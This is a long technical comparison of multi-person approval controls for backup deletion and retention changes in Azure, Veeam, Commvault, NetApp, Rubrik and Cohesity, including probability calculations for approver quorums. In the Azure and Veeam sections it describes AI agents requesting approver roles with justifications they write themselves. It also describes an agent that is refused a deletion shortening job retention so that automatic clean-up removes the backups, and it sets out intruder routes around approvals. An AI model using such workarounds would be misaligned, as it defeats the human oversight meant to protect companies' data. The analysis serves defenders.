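If a service account does need to run a protected operation, a person probably has to assign it the role on the guard. According to Microsoft, administrators can assign roles in PIM to programs as well as people, and an "active" assignment takes effect without the holder doing anything. But the PIM guide describes activation by users and, as a preview feature, by AI agents with their own identities. Microsoft presents self-activation by agents as new, which suggests that ordinary service accounts can't do it. A person would therefore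 decide whether to allow the operation when assigning the role, possibly long before the program deletes anything, and the permission would last until the assignment ends.

An agent with its own identity can request the Backup MUA Operator role when it needs it. Microsoft describes this feature in the Azure in China edition of its guide, and each agent needs an E7 license. A person first makes the agent eligible. The agent then sends Azure Resource Manager a request with the role, the duration and a written justification. Under Microsoft's general rule, all assignments of a role follow the same settings, so an approval requirement on Backup MUA Operator should apply to agents too. If nobody has configured an approver, the agent's request should go through automatically, as a person's would.

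Microsoft blocks agents from holding many of the most powerful roles in a company's directory. That block doesn't seem to cover Backup MUA Operator, which is a role on an Azure resource rather than in the directory. The main protection is to keep agents off the list of eligible accounts or to have a person review their requests. The reviewer would see a reason written by the agent, and experiments have tested whether a plausible reason is enough to win approval.

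Microsoft's developers have also worked on letting AI agents manage the guard's link to a vault. In April 2026, *feat(azurebackup): Add security configure-mua command for Multi-User Authorization* (shrja-ms, 2026) proposed adding a command for this to the software agents use to operate Azure. An agent turns multi-user authorization on for a vault by supplying the guard's identifier, and turns it off by leaving the identifier out. An agent that meant to protect a vault but forgot the identifier would therefore ask Azure to remove the protection. Azure would refuse unless the agent had an active Backup MUA Operator role on the guard.

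## Veeam: a second administrator approves each deletion

In Veeam Backup & Replication, which companies usually run on their own server, a second administrator approves a single deletion, whereas an Azure approver gives the requester a temporary role that covers any protected operation. Veeam calls its feature four-eyes authorization and has offered it since version 12.1. A company has to turn it on and needs a license that includes it.

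### One approval, one deletion

Suppose an administrator tries to delete the backups of VM01, a retired virtual machine. According to Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization*, the software holds the deletion as a request, shows it under "Pending approvals" in the console and emails the people on the company's general notification list. Another administrator then approves or rejects it. Requesters can withdraw their own requests by rejecting them, but can't approve them. If nobody answers within seven days by default, the software rejects the request. The company can set this period to anything from 1 to 30 days.

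Approval releases only the stored request, so an intruder in the requester's account can't wait for a genuine approval and use it to do something else, as they could in Azure. The intruder has to submit their own request, and the colleague who reviews it may wonder why somebody wants to delete the backups of a working server.

The approver also gets more information from the system than an Azure approver does. The sample event record in Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization Request Expired* lists the operation and its target ("Delete backup VM01") and the account that made the request. The record has no field for a reason or for the number of recovery points affected, but an approver who is a backup administrator can look at the backup on the same server before deciding.

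The disadvantage is that the two people are often close colleagues with identical rights, who may get used to approving each other's requests. At first, only another Backup Administrator could approve a request, but now a Security Administrator can too. *MFA and 4-Eyes Authorization for the Solo Admin* (eblack, 2026), a guide on Veeam's community site, describes a Security Administrator as able to approve requests but not to configure jobs or reach backup data. Giving this role to someone outside the backup team brings Veeam closer to Azure's separation between the two administrators.

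Companies can assign either role to a user group instead of to named people. If the group belongs to the company's central directory, whoever controls the directory can presumably add an account to the group without approval, because Veeam requires approval only for changes to its own list of users and groups. An intruder who controls the directory could therefore add an account to act as the second administrator. Assigning the roles to named accounts outside the directory would avoid this.

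### Bulk approvals and expired requests

An administrator who finds 40 requests waiting can approve them all at once, although the software stores each one separately. This is convenient after a migration, when the company has retired 40 servers. But if one of the requests would delete the backups of a live database, approving the batch approves that deletion too. An intruder could exploit this by submitting a harmful request during a large clean-up.

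Expiry is safer in principle, because the data survives if everyone ignores the request, but one user's test seemed to show otherwise. In *Four-Eyes Authorization*, a thread grzegorz started on Veeam's forum, stewsie described shortening the expiry period to one day, requesting the deletion of a backup file and telling the other administrators to leave the request alone. The request expired after almost two days, and the file was gone, although nobody had approved the deletion.

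Veeam's chief product officer replied that the software automatically rejects expired requests, and a product manager asked for a support case if stewsie could confirm the problem. Stewsie reran the test and reported that it "worked as expected", but nobody explained the first result. The software's routine clean-up might have removed the file during those two days, or that early release might have had a fault. One result that didn't recur is weak evidence of a defect, but it is a good reason to test expiry on an unimportant backup before relying on it.

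### Shortening a job's retention is not on the list

In Veeam, retention is mostly a setting in the backup job, the scheduled task that makes the backups. The table compares the operations that require approval in Veeam with some that Veeam doesn't list as requiring it.

| Operation | Does Veeam list it as needing a second administrator? |
|---|---|
| Deleting backup files or snapshots | Yes |
| Deleting records of unavailable backups from the configuration database | Yes |
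| Removing backup repositories (the places where Veeam stores backups) or other storage | Yes |
| Adding, changing or deleting users and groups | Yes |
| Switching multifactor authentication on or off for everyone, or resetting it for one user | Yes |
| Changing the automatic logoff setting | Yes |
| Removing a cloud repository or service provider, or deleting certain backups, in Veeam's service for storing backups with a provider | Yes |
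| Switching off four-eyes authorization | Yes |
| Reducing or disabling the immutability period on certain Linux repositories | Yes, since version 13.1 |
| Shortening a job's retention | No |
| Changing encryption settings | No |

Most of the list dates from March 2026. The row on immutability comes from the release notes for version 13.1, in which Veeam (2026) added that approval in July. Neither document mentions job retention. Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization Enabled*, an event reference updated in October 2026, gives codes for the operations that four-eyes authorization records. They cover deletions, security settings and, new in 13.1, repository updates, but not changes to jobs. Another code covers "other operations", so the reference doesn't quite settle whether shortening a job's retention needs approval.

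Veeam likely made this omission because it built the first version "mainly for delete operations." A product manager gave that explanation on the forum, in *Feature request*, when Sorrentino asked Veeam to cover changes to encryption, and said the company might add other tasks later.

If the documentation is complete, one administrator can cut a job's retention from 365 days to 7 without approval, and the software will then delete the 358 older daily recovery points unless they are immutable. The same administrator would need a colleague's approval to delete a single backup file by hand. A mistake like Potthast's would therefore take effect without a second person reviewing it.

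In *Feature Request*, a forum thread about locking backups against mistakes, Veeam product manager Hannes Kasparick suggested four-eyes authorization because two people would then have to make the mistake. That is true of deletions, but one person can still get a retention setting wrong, which weakens this assurance to customers. Commvault's *Dual Approval for Retention and Copy Configuration Changes* describes a rule requiring approval for such changes, so it is technically feasible.

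Another job setting automatically deletes the backups of machines that have disappeared from a job, or that an administrator has excluded from it, after a chosen number of days. Veeam's *Retention Policy for Deleted Items* strongly recommends setting at least seven days to prevent unwanted data loss. An administrator who excludes a server and sets a short period can therefore lose that server's backups without requesting a deletion.

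Veeam addresses shortened retention with immutability. *Immutability for Object Storage Repositories* explains that if an attacker reduces retention from five days to one, the retention policy still can't remove immutable data. How many backups this saves depends on the immutability period. Suppose a company keeps daily backups for 365 days but makes each immutable for only 30. If someone cuts retention to 7 days, about 335 recovery points immediately lose all protection. Those between 8 and 30 days old survive until their immutability expires, so the company has up to about three weeks to notice and reverse the change before it loses them too.

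A company that needs a year of history therefore has to make its backups immutable for a year and pay for storage it can't free early. Version 13.1 now requires a second administrator to approve shortening that period, but Veeam names only two kinds of repository where this applies: its hardened Linux repositories and ordinary Linux ones in "governance mode", a weaker form of immutability in which a system administrator can still delete backups.

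### Scripts and AI agents cannot delete backups

When four-eyes authorization is on, Veeam refuses deletions attempted through PowerShell, which administrators use for scripts; the REST API, which other programs use to control Veeam; and Enterprise Manager, a web portal for managing several backup servers. It doesn't create a request for a second administrator to approve in these cases.

Programs can't approve requests through these interfaces either. When Novak, in *Four-eyes powershell authorization*, asked for a way to do so with a script, two Veeam employees said the omission was deliberate. One warned that any such script could be used for malicious activity. The other said the feature's purpose was "being accountable for a manual informed approval", which a script can't give. The newest version of the REST API still has only two calls for four-eyes authorization, both for reading past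 events.

This is a stricter barrier than Azure's for an AI agent working through PowerShell or the REST API, because the agent's deletion never becomes a request that an approver could be persuaded to grant. The agent would have to persuade an administrator to start the deletion in the console, and a second administrator would have to approve it.

The REST API offers "Edit Job" alongside "Delete Backup", and Veeam's documentation lists only deletions as restricted. Veeam's *Step 2. Edit Job Name and Retention Settings* describes how to change retention in Enterprise Manager as well. If a company tells an agent to free disk space and Veeam refuses its deletion, the agent could apparently shorten a job's retention and let the clean-up remove the old backups, with no person involved. The agent could do this without bad intent, since shortening retention is a normal way to save space. A company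 that relies on the refusal should therefore also deny the agent's account the right to edit jobs.

Agents that operate a browser or a desktop are a separate risk. Veeam now documents how to manage four-eyes authorization in its web interface, so an agent signed in there as an administrator could probably submit requests and approve other people's. Multifactor authentication makes this harder only if the agent can't use an administrator's open session.

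Since version 13.1, Veeam's own assistant, Veeam Intelligence, can also carry out tasks that include job control and repository management. Veeam subjects these actions to "workflow-based approval controls" so that administrators keep oversight, but it doesn't specify that a second administrator must approve them. If the person who gave the assistant a task can also approve it, the approval is a confirmation prompt rather than multi-person authorization.

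### What the refusal costs

Much of the inconvenience falls on service providers, which run backups for many customers. In *Four-Eyes Authorization with Enterprise Manager*, Henke reported that his customers could no longer delete their own backups because the software blocked every deletion from their self-service portal, which works through Enterprise Manager. A Veeam product manager couldn't promise support for Enterprise Manager and expected the feature to come to a newer portal instead. Novak had wanted scripted approvals because the console he used to manage customers' servers couldn't handle approval requests.

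Providers also run into operations that should require approval but don't. In *Feature request*, Iqbal asked Veeam to require approval for removing a customer from a provider's server, because the removal takes effect immediately and also deletes the customer's virtual machines. A product manager added his vote to the request.

Besides deletions, four-eyes authorization blocks people from overwriting files in the console's file view, and in version 12.1 this block extended to scheduled copy jobs. In *File Copy of Configuration Backup not working on v12.1*, bct44 found that jobs copying the backup server's own configuration to other sites had stopped working. Veeam's chief product officer called this "collateral damage". At first, users had to switch off four-eyes authorization to keep those jobs running. Veeam then supplied a registry setting that allows the overwriting, which customers on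 version 12.3 still had to add by hand.

Some administrators switch the feature off for routine maintenance. In the comments on eblack's guide, Chris Childerhose wrote that four-eyes authorization is "a pain" during patching, so his team disables it and enables it again afterwards. Disabling it takes a second person's approval, but any administrator can then delete any backup that isn't immutable, and scripts can delete backups again too. The feature stays off until someone turns it back on, whereas an Azure role expires by itself. An approver should treat a request to disable four-eyes authorization as more dangerous than a request to delete one backup, and should check afterwards that it is on again.

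### A site with only one administrator

Veeam tells customers to have at least two administrators before they enable the feature. In *Four-Eyes authorization cannot be unchecked*, Stibor describes how the software let him enable it with only one. He then couldn't disable it or add a second administrator, because either change needed another administrator's approval.

David Domask, a Veeam product analyst, was surprised because the software has a check that should prevent this. He recommended opening a support case, but Stibor used the free edition and Veeam rejected the case. Domask also suggested using a Windows administrator on the backup server as the missing second administrator, since Windows administrators have full access to Veeam even if nobody has added them to its user list. Stibor didn't report whether this worked.

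If it does work, an intruder can escape the lockout as easily as an honest administrator with the same Windows rights. Veeam could close this route only by making lockouts harder to escape, which would be a serious problem for a company whose second administrator has just resigned.

eblack suggests several ways for a lone administrator to use the feature. The best is to have an outside partner, such as the company's IT supplier, hold the approving account and confirm each request directly with the administrator before accepting it. That brings in a real second person, although the partner may know little about which backups the company needs. Another option is a second account whose credentials the administrator keeps offline in a sealed envelope. eblack rates this as strong too, and it should stop an intruder who has stolen only the everyday password. As in Azure, though, one person with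 two accounts won't catch their own misunderstandings. eblack considers an ordinary second account on the same machine weak, because whoever steals the first password can probably reach the second as well.

### Whoever controls the server can get around the approval

Veeam says that four-eyes authorization can't protect backups if someone compromises the backup server. The server stores the requests, checks who has approved them and carries out the deletions, so an intruder who controls it doesn't need a second administrator's approval. In Azure, Microsoft runs the service that performs the check, but Veeam's customers have to secure the server themselves. eblack recommends running Veeam on the company's ready-made Linux appliance instead of on Windows, so that an intruder can't use Windows administrator rights to take over the server. Someone who controls the host that the appliance runs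 on could still compromise it.

An intruder may not need Veeam to delete backups. The forum user grzegorz kept his backups on a disk attached to the backup server and asked how to stop someone from deleting the files directly. An experienced forum member answered that four-eyes authorization covers only actions inside Veeam, and that grzegorz needed immutable backups to protect the files.

Immutability also protects backups if the second administrator wrongly approves a deletion, because Veeam still won't delete an immutable backup. However, as the same forum member warned grzegorz, an attacker with administrative access to the storage device could still wipe the disk that holds the immutable files.

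## Commvault and NetApp: which changes count as shortening retention

Veeam requires a second administrator for deletions but apparently not for shortening a job's retention. A vendor that wants to require approval for both has to define which edits shorten retention, and comparing the old and new number of days isn't enough. Commvault, another backup vendor, has published the fullest definition, a list of changes that need what it calls dual approval. NetApp, which makes storage systems, leaves more of the decision to customers, who choose which storage commands need approval.

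### What Commvault counts as a cut

Commvault attaches retention settings to each "copy", the backups a company keeps in one storage location under one policy. Commvault's *Manage Backup Retention and Recover Storage Space (Data Aging)* defines basic retention as a number of days and a number of cycles. A cycle is a full backup plus the later partial backups that depend on it. The software deletes a backup only after it has exceeded both numbers. Extended rules keep selected full backups for longer, such as the last one of each month for a year.

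An administrator can therefore shorten retention in several ways, and Commvault's list covers these:

| Kind of change | What needs approval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer days | Lowering the days in basic retention or in an extended rule | 365 days becomes 90 |
| Infinite to finite | Replacing unlimited retention with a number of days | "Forever" becomes ten years |
| Fewer cycles | Lowering the cycles in basic retention | 12 weekly cycles become 2 |
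| Removal of an extended rule | Deleting the rule altogether | Yearly backups lose their extra protection |
| Less frequent kept copies | Switching an extended rule to a longer interval | One backup a day becomes one a month |
| Fewer snapshots | Lowering the number of snapshots to keep | 48 snapshots become 12 |
| A different unit | Switching between a number of snapshots and basic retention, in either direction | 30 days of hourly snapshots become 30 snapshots |
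| Temporary storage | Turning the copy into a "spool copy" | Retention falls to zero |

The number of cycles matters most when backups stop. Suppose a server's backups fail in January and nobody notices until June. By then the 30 days have run out, but the last cycles survive because no newer ones have replaced them. If someone had lowered the number of cycles, fewer of those old backups would be left.

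Changing infinite retention to ten years may delete nothing for years, so an approver who checks only for immediate deletions would see no harm in it. Switching from a number of days to a number of snapshots (records of a volume's state that the storage system itself keeps) can cause deletions much sooner. With hourly snapshots, a 30-day setting keeps 720 recovery points, while a 30-snapshot setting covers just over a day. Commvault requires approval for switching in either direction between days and snapshots, probably because the software can't determine which setting is shorter without the snapshot schedule.

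The spool option shortens retention without anyone typing a smaller number. Commvault's *Data Aging and Storage Policy Copies* describes a spool copy as a temporary holding area with a retention of 0 days and 0 cycles. Once the software has copied the data elsewhere, the next clean-up removes all of it from the spool copy.

### A cut that leaves the number of days unchanged

Suppose a company makes a full backup of a file server every night. Basic retention is Commvault's default of 30 days and one cycle, and an extended rule keeps a "Daily Full" for 365 days, so the company has 365 recovery points. An administrator then changes the rule from "Daily Full" to "Monthly Full" but leaves the retention period at 365 days.

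Basic retention still protects the latest 30 backups. For the rest of the year, the new rule keeps only the last full backup of each month, which adds about 11. The company loses 324 of its 365 recovery points (89%) and keeps about 41, although the settings page still shows 365 days. If an employee created a spreadsheet on 3 March and deleted it on 20 March, by summer none of the surviving backups would contain it.

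An approval rule that compared only the number of days would allow this change without approval. Commvault requires approval for it because it ranks the intervals from all full backups through hourly, daily, weekly, monthly, quarterly and half-yearly to yearly, and any move towards yearly needs approval.

Commvault employees told DanC (2024), in *change extended retention*, that such changes also apply to existing backups, starting with the next clean-up job. By default that job runs every day at noon, so a change saved at 11:55 could start deleting data five minutes later.

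One employee suggested switching off the clean-up, changing the retention, and running a forecast report that shows how the new settings would affect each backup. The administrator would switch the clean-up on again only if the forecast looked right. The report would be very useful to an approver, who could see the 324 recovery points that would be deleted instead of just a changed word in a menu. But this method produces the report only after someone has changed the settings, and that change itself needs approval. An approver could solve this by requiring the clean-up to stay off until both people have read the forecast.

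### Which copies the rule covers

By default, Commvault requires approval for retention cuts only on copies associated with Air Gap Protect, its managed cloud storage. A company that keeps its backups on its own disks has to turn on a setting, `nEnableDualAuthForReduceRetention`, to require approval for those copies too. Until it does, one administrator can make the change from daily to monthly without approval.

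According to Commvault's page on retention, shortening retention needs approval by default only on Air Gap Protect storage. However, *Using the Default Multi-Person Authorization Operations in the Command Center* lists "Update Storage Policy Copy" among the operations that need approval, without limiting it to one kind of storage. Since retention is a setting of the copy, an administrator could reasonably conclude that every cut needs approval. Companies should therefore test a cut on an unimportant copy of each storage type.

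The default also seems to apply to the storage that needs it least. A Commvault employee wrote in a 2024 forum thread that the company has introduced Compliance Lock, its form of immutability, for all Air Gap Protect storage. Commvault's *Editing a Storage Copy* states that nobody can lower the retention of a locked copy. If both statements still hold, an administrator has to get the lock removed before approval of a retention cut matters. Backups on the customer's own disks may have neither a lock nor an approval rule.

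That thread, *How to get past this error of Worm Storage Policy*, began when ErickOR (2024) described running out of cloud storage after using 50 terabytes in about six months. The lock blocked an attempt to cut retention from 365 days to 180. To remove it, ErickOR had to sign a waiver and wait for Commvault to issue a code, and by then a support ticket had been open for two weeks. A newer version offered a quicker procedure, but ErickOR couldn't install the license for it because the storage was full.

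In the quicker procedure, a colleague's approval replaces the signed waiver. Mauro (2024) worried in *Compliance Lock Self Service* that this gave one person full authority, but a Commvault employee tested it and reported that the lock stayed on until a second administrator approved. Customers of Commvault's cloud service need two levels of approval to remove a lock. The second normally comes from outside the customer's company, either from Commvault or from the service provider that manages the customer's backups. But if the provider has already given the first approval, Commvault grants the second automatically, so the provider's decision can satisfy both levels.

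On locked copies, Commvault also requires approval for some changes that don't shorten retention, such as choosing a different source for the copy, changing the date from which it collects backups, or disabling the copy. These changes don't remove old backups but could leave the company without recent ones.

### Who may approve, and what happens when nobody can

One approval is enough by default, and it can come from any other member of the "master" group of administrators. Companies can raise the number or choose a different group for each operation. According to Commvault's *FAQ for Multi-Person Authorization*, approvers must belong to the group but need no specific permissions. A company could therefore appoint as an approver a records manager who knows how long it must keep its accounts but has no right to delete anything.

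The group must have at least as many members as required approvals. If the requester is the only member of the default master group, the software emails them instructions to add members and resubmit the request. If the company has chosen another group and it is too small, the request eventually times out, after ten days by default according to a longer version of the Commvault FAQ. Someone then has to add approvers and resubmit it.

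In both cases, the data survives. But in the 2024 thread that Mauro started, a Commvault employee wrote that the software automatically approved an administrator's request if there was no other administrator. The current FAQ describes the email instead, so Commvault may have changed this, and a company on an older version should check. Changing the membership of an approver group also needs approval, and Commvault doesn't explain how a lone approver would get it. Stibor's lockout in Veeam began with the same problem.

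Administrators can't delete Commvault's approval rules. They can disable them, but the software turns them back on after 24 hours. Configuration changes need another administrator's approval, and disabling a rule presumably counts as one. This is safer than in Veeam, where the feature stays off until someone turns it back on. However, Commvault's clean-up runs at noon by default, so any 24-hour period includes a run. If someone shortens retention while the rule is off, the software will usually mark the old backups for deletion before the rule is back on, and the shorter setting will remain.

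New customers of a service provider have a longer gap. Commvault's *Multi-Person Authorization for Companies* describes a seven-day period in which the software doesn't enforce approval for newly added users, so that the customer can set up approvers and exclusions.

### NetApp attaches approval to commands

ONTAP, the operating system of NetApp's storage systems, runs beneath the backup software and keeps its own snapshots. NetApp's *Learn about ONTAP multi-admin verification* describes an approval feature in which customers create one rule for each command they want to protect. Each rule can specify its own approval group and number of approvers.

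When an administrator enters a protected command, ONTAP holds it and creates a request. Members of the approval group can approve, veto or ignore the request, but nobody can approve their own. One veto is final. After approval, the administrator enters the command again and ONTAP runs it. By default, one approval is enough, the approvers have an hour to answer, and the administrator then has another hour to finish the command. Companies can extend either period to 14 days.

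The request contains the command and its parameters, such as the name of the volume to delete. Unlike Commvault's approvers, NetApp's must have the privileges to run the command themselves. This makes them more likely to understand it, but a company can't make someone outside the storage team an approver without giving that person considerable power over the storage.

ONTAP's multi-admin verification is off by default, and turning it on doesn't by itself protect any snapshots. NetApp's *Manage multi-admin verification* (2026) lists three ordinary commands that are covered as soon as the feature is on. Two concern administrators' logins, and the third, `set`, changes the settings of a command session. ONTAP also protects the feature's own configuration. Customers must add any other commands themselves, and the number they can choose from has grown from 22 in the first version to about 150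 in version 9.19.1.

A rule requiring approval for `volume snapshot delete` doesn't cover changes to snapshot policies, which determine how many snapshots ONTAP keeps, or to the policies' schedules, which have their own commands. NetApp's *What commands should be controlled by MAV* therefore recommends considering the whole `volume snapshot` family. That family doesn't include `volume delete`, which removes a volume together with its snapshots. ONTAP holds a deleted volume in a recovery queue, for 12 hours in NetApp's example, but `volume recovery-queue purge` empties the queue early, so customers need another rule for that command.

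ONTAP checks any conditions in a rule against the system as it is before the change. In NetApp's example, a rule covers modifying volumes of 5 gigabytes, so shrinking such a volume to 2 gigabytes needs approval, but enlarging one from 2 gigabytes to 5 does not. If conditions work the same way for snapshot policies, a customer can't write a rule that covers only reductions, and either every edit to a policy needs approval, including one that keeps more snapshots, or none does. Commvault's list avoids this problem because it is based on how the new setting compares with the old one.

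### Scheduled deletion can't wait for a person

Expired snapshots have to be deleted, or the storage fills up. When ONTAP's own policies delete them, the approval rules don't apply, according to NetApp's *Can MAV prevent scheduled snapshot auto deletion*. But many companies use separate backup software that creates snapshots and later sends ONTAP a command to delete them. ONTAP holds that command for approval, as it would an administrator's.

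This causes trouble even for NetApp's own backup software. NetApp's *Snapshots Not Deleted After Retention Expiry When Multi-Admin Verification (MAV) Is Enabled* reports that SnapCenter can't delete expired snapshots once the feature is on, so they accumulate. NetApp's *Veeam backups fail when MAV is enabled* reports that Veeam's backups fail too, because Veeam can't delete the temporary snapshot it takes for each backup. One customer asked NetApp to let companies exempt the account that Veeam uses.

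Requiring people to approve these deletions would do more harm than good. A company with 200 volumes that each lose one expired snapshot a day would create 200 requests a day, nearly all harmless, and each would lapse after an hour. Approvers would soon stop reading them. NetApp says the feature isn't intended for heavily automated workflows and suggests using conditions to keep those workflows separate from it.

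In *How does Multi-admin verification affect Commvault Intellisnap snapshot deletion* (2023), a thread on NetApp's forum, a user wanted to require approval for snapshot deletions but feared that this would stop Commvault from removing its own snapshots. The published solution, which came through a reseller, was a rule that exempts snapshots whose names match Commvault's naming pattern. All other snapshot deletions still need approval.

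The exemption depends on the snapshot's name, not on who deletes it. NetApp's *Manage multi-admin verification rules for protected operations in ONTAP* warns that any administrator can delete or rename the excluded snapshots. In NetApp's example, the rule excludes snapshots whose names begin with "hourly", "daily" or "weekly". Suppose a volume has 24 hourly, 30 daily and 52 weekly snapshots, plus two made by hand before upgrades. The rule protects only the two made by hand, and a single administrator could delete the other 106 even if the company required five approvers. Companies that use such exemptions should also require approval for renaming snapshots, because otherwise someone could give a protected snapshot an exempt name.

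It makes more sense for people to approve the retention policy once and let the software carry it out. Scheduled deletion then needs no approval, but any change that would make the software delete more does. In ONTAP, this means letting snapshots expire without approval but requiring it for the commands that edit snapshot policies. When Commvault manages the snapshots, the policy is in Commvault, so the approval has to happen there too.

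A company that combines the two products can easily end up with neither requiring a second person's approval. This happens when it exempts Commvault's snapshots in ONTAP so that clean-up works, and leaves Commvault's dual approval at its default, which covers only Air Gap Protect. One administrator can then lower the number of snapshots Commvault keeps from 48 to 12. Commvault sends the deletions, and ONTAP accepts them because the snapshot names match the exemption. Extending Commvault's dual approval to other storage prevents this, although an administrator with sufficient rights in ONTAP can still delete the exempt snapshots directly.

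## Rubrik and Cohesity: approval by quorum

Commvault and NetApp let a company require more than one approval. Rubrik and another backup vendor, Cohesity, build their features around what they call a quorum, meaning that a request needs *k* approvals from *n* possible approvers. The protection this gives depends on how *k* compares with *n* and on what the software does when an approver refuses.

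### How Rubrik holds a request

Rubrik uses policies called SLA (service level agreement) domains to set how often it makes backups and how long it keeps them. According to Rubrik's *Quorum Authorization*, companies can require approval for modifying or deleting an SLA domain, deleting backups, pausing protection, or changing where Rubrik archives older backups.

A company writes its own approval policies, which can cover chosen objects such as a single database, everything on one cluster of storage machines, everything under one SLA domain, or system settings such as the removal of a cluster. It can require approval for its payroll database but not for its test machines. In Azure, by contrast, an exclusion on a guard applies to every vault linked to that guard.

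If an administrator tries to delete a backup of the payroll database, Rubrik's cloud service holds the deletion as a pending request. The service carries out the deletion once enough approvers agree, and discards the request if someone denies it or it expires. By default, approval from one colleague is enough.

Rubrik has separate time limits for approving a request and for executing it. Its sample configuration allows 24 hours for approval and 8 hours for execution. The execution limit matters when the requester wants to run the deletion later, for example after checking that a migration has worked. *Quorum-Based Authorization Techniques* (2025), a patent application that shares Rubrik's terms and many of its features, describes a system in which the requester picks automatic or manual execution. For manual execution, the approver can set the time window. Rubrik's product may differ from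 the application in places.

The application lists assigning an SLA domain as a separate protected action. As in Azure, an administrator can shorten retention by switching policies instead of editing one, for example by moving a database from a three-year domain to a seven-day one. An approval policy should therefore cover both editing and assigning domains. If one request triggers several approval policies, the system requires approval under each. A company could require one approval from finance and another from IT before anyone deletes payroll backups.

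### Protecting the quorum from administrators

An intruder with an administrator's account could try to create a second account and make it an approver, or reset a real approver's password. The patent application describes a design that blocks both. Nobody may both manage user access and approve requests, so a global administrator can cancel anyone's request but can't approve it. A separate quorum administrator must agree to any change to an approver's account. The same agreement is needed to weaken a policy, whether by removing objects or protected actions from it or by exempting an account.

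Rubrik also lists changes to the quorum configuration among its protected operations. But according to its documentation, a program that updates a policy must always restate the number of approvals, because leaving it out "results in undefined behavior". A script written only to add a protected action could therefore change the quorum by accident, so whoever approves such an update should check the number afterwards.

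Administrators can also send commands directly to a Rubrik cluster instead of through the cloud service. Rubrik enforces approval policies there too by default, but a company can switch this off for individual policies. If it does, someone with rights on the cluster can presumably delete the payroll backups without approval.

### Vendor support as a party to the decision

In September 2023 Rubrik described an older arrangement for SLA domains with "retention lock", a setting that stops anyone from reducing retention. The customer named at least two trusted employees, and both had to authorize a change to the retention before Rubrik's support staff made it. Lengthening retention needed no authorization.

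Under that arrangement, an intruder who controlled every administrator's account still couldn't shorten retention in the software and had to convince Rubrik's support staff that two particular people had agreed to it. That is a real obstacle, although attackers have deceived company help desks. Quorum Authorization is quicker and covers many more operations. By default it still involves two employees, the requester and one approver, but nobody outside the company.

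Cohesity involves its support staff in controlling access to the operating system beneath the backup software. Cohesity's security hardening guide (2026) advises customers never to give one person both the administrator and support account passwords. Since version 6.8, the customer's staff need a one-time approval from Cohesity to carry out sensitive support operations through a remote command line, even if they all agree. These controls matter because someone with enough power over the operating system might destroy backups without triggering a quorum request.

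Oracle's customers approve the work that its support staff propose. Oracle's *Quorum* gives an example for the company's backup appliance, where Oracle's engineers draw up a repair plan that needs a powerful login. An administrator called Bob asks to enable the login for six hours, and two colleagues must approve. As in Azure, the colleagues approve temporary access rather than individual commands, so they rely on Bob to follow the plan.

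### Cohesity's quorum groups

A Cohesity customer puts its approvers in a quorum group and sets an approval threshold and a time limit. According to Cohesity, the software executes the operation as soon as the group reaches the threshold.

Cohesity's patent *Quorum in a distributed system* (2024) describes the steps in more detail, though again the product may differ. When an administrator requests a protected operation on a storage cluster, the cluster rejects the request and directs them to a cloud management service. The administrator signs in there and makes the request again. Some cluster users have no account on the cloud service, so a thief with only a cluster password couldn't submit a request. The service then notifies all the approvers and starts a timer, which is 30 minutes in the patent's example.

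The threshold can be a fixed number of approvers, a majority or everyone. It can also require approvals from different groups. A company could require one approval from its storage engineers and one from its records managers, so that someone who understands the system and someone who knows how long the company must keep the data both approve every deletion.

In one version described in the patent, the service waits for the timer to run out even after it has enough approvals, so that an approver who clicked the wrong button can change their answer. Cohesity's guide describes immediate execution, so the last person to approve apparently can't change theirs.

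Cohesity also sells NetBackup, an older backup product with a simpler rule. Cohesity's *About multiperson authorization* describes one requester and one approver, who can't be the same person. The protected operations include expiring backups, and Cohesity's *NetBackup operations that need multi-person authorization* also lists changing when they expire. NetBackup appliances have a feature called Secure Quorum, but the operations that Veritas' *System Health Insights User Guide* lists for it are changes to the security administrators and the quorum settings, not deletions of backups.

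### Why a larger pool can weaken the rule

Suppose each approver independently lets a harmful request through with probability 0.3. If two named people must both approve, the request passes with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but researchers have measured real approval rates for coding agents.

Now suppose the company has five approvers, any two approvals are enough, and refusals don't count. If all five answer, the harmful request fails only when nobody approves it or exactly one person does:

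- Nobody approves: 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.168
- Exactly one approves: 5 × 0.3 × 0.7<sup>4</sup> = 0.360

The request therefore passes with probability 1 − 0.168 − 0.360 = 0.47. Adding three approvers has made the harmful deletion about five times as likely. As with collusion, each new approver adds another chance of a yes, and careful approvers can't cancel the approvals of careless ones. With ten approvers, the probability is 0.85.

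In general, when *k* approvals out of *n* are enough and each approver passes the request with probability *p*, the chance that it goes through is

P = Σ<sub>i=k</sub><sup>n</sup> C(n, i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−i</sup>

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. Raising *k* along with *n* solves much of the problem. Three approvals out of five give 0.16, and six out of ten give 0.05. *Access Control*, an unofficial study guide to Cohesity's products, reports that Cohesity recommends a majority of this kind. But a majority helps only if the approvers are more often right than wrong. If each of them passed 60% of harmful requests, three out of five would pass 68% and five out of nine would pass 73%.

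The same study guide indicates that when a member of the quorum group makes a request, Cohesity counts it as that member's approval. If so, an intruder who has stolen a member's account needs only two of the other four people to approve to reach a threshold of three. The chance of success is 0.35, compared with 0.16 for someone outside the group. Cohesity's hardening guide doesn't mention this rule, and the study guide is weak evidence for it, but a company can check by having a member make one harmless request.

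A large pool is useful because people go on vacation. If each approver has an 80% chance of answering in time, two named approvers will both answer only 64% of the time, while at least two out of five will answer 99% of the time. A company could get most of both benefits if the software picked two available people from the pool and asked only them.

The calculations also assume that the approvers make mistakes independently. If all five read the same misleading description and would react to it in the same way, the probability stays at 0.3 however many approvals the company requires.

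An intruder can also ask repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.09 probability of success, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 0.61. Real approvers would probably become suspicious before the tenth, but different people may see different requests. To address this, the system in Cohesity's patent alerts an administrator when someone keeps requesting an operation without reaching the quorum.

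### What one refusal does

If all five approvers must answer and a single refusal ends the request, a harmful deletion passes only when all five approve it. The probability of that is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.002, which is roughly 200 times lower than when any two of the same five can approve the deletion and refusals are ignored.

Rubrik and Oracle let one denial end a request, but neither waits for everyone to answer. Rubrik discards a request that an approver has denied and gives no minimum number of denials. It carries out a request as soon as the request has enough approvals, unless the requester chose to run it manually. With two approvals required, a harmful request passes if the first two people to answer both approve, which has a probability of 0.09 whether the pool has five members or fifty. Oracle requires two approvals "and no denials", so the probability is the same if nobody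 else objects before Bob acts on the approval.

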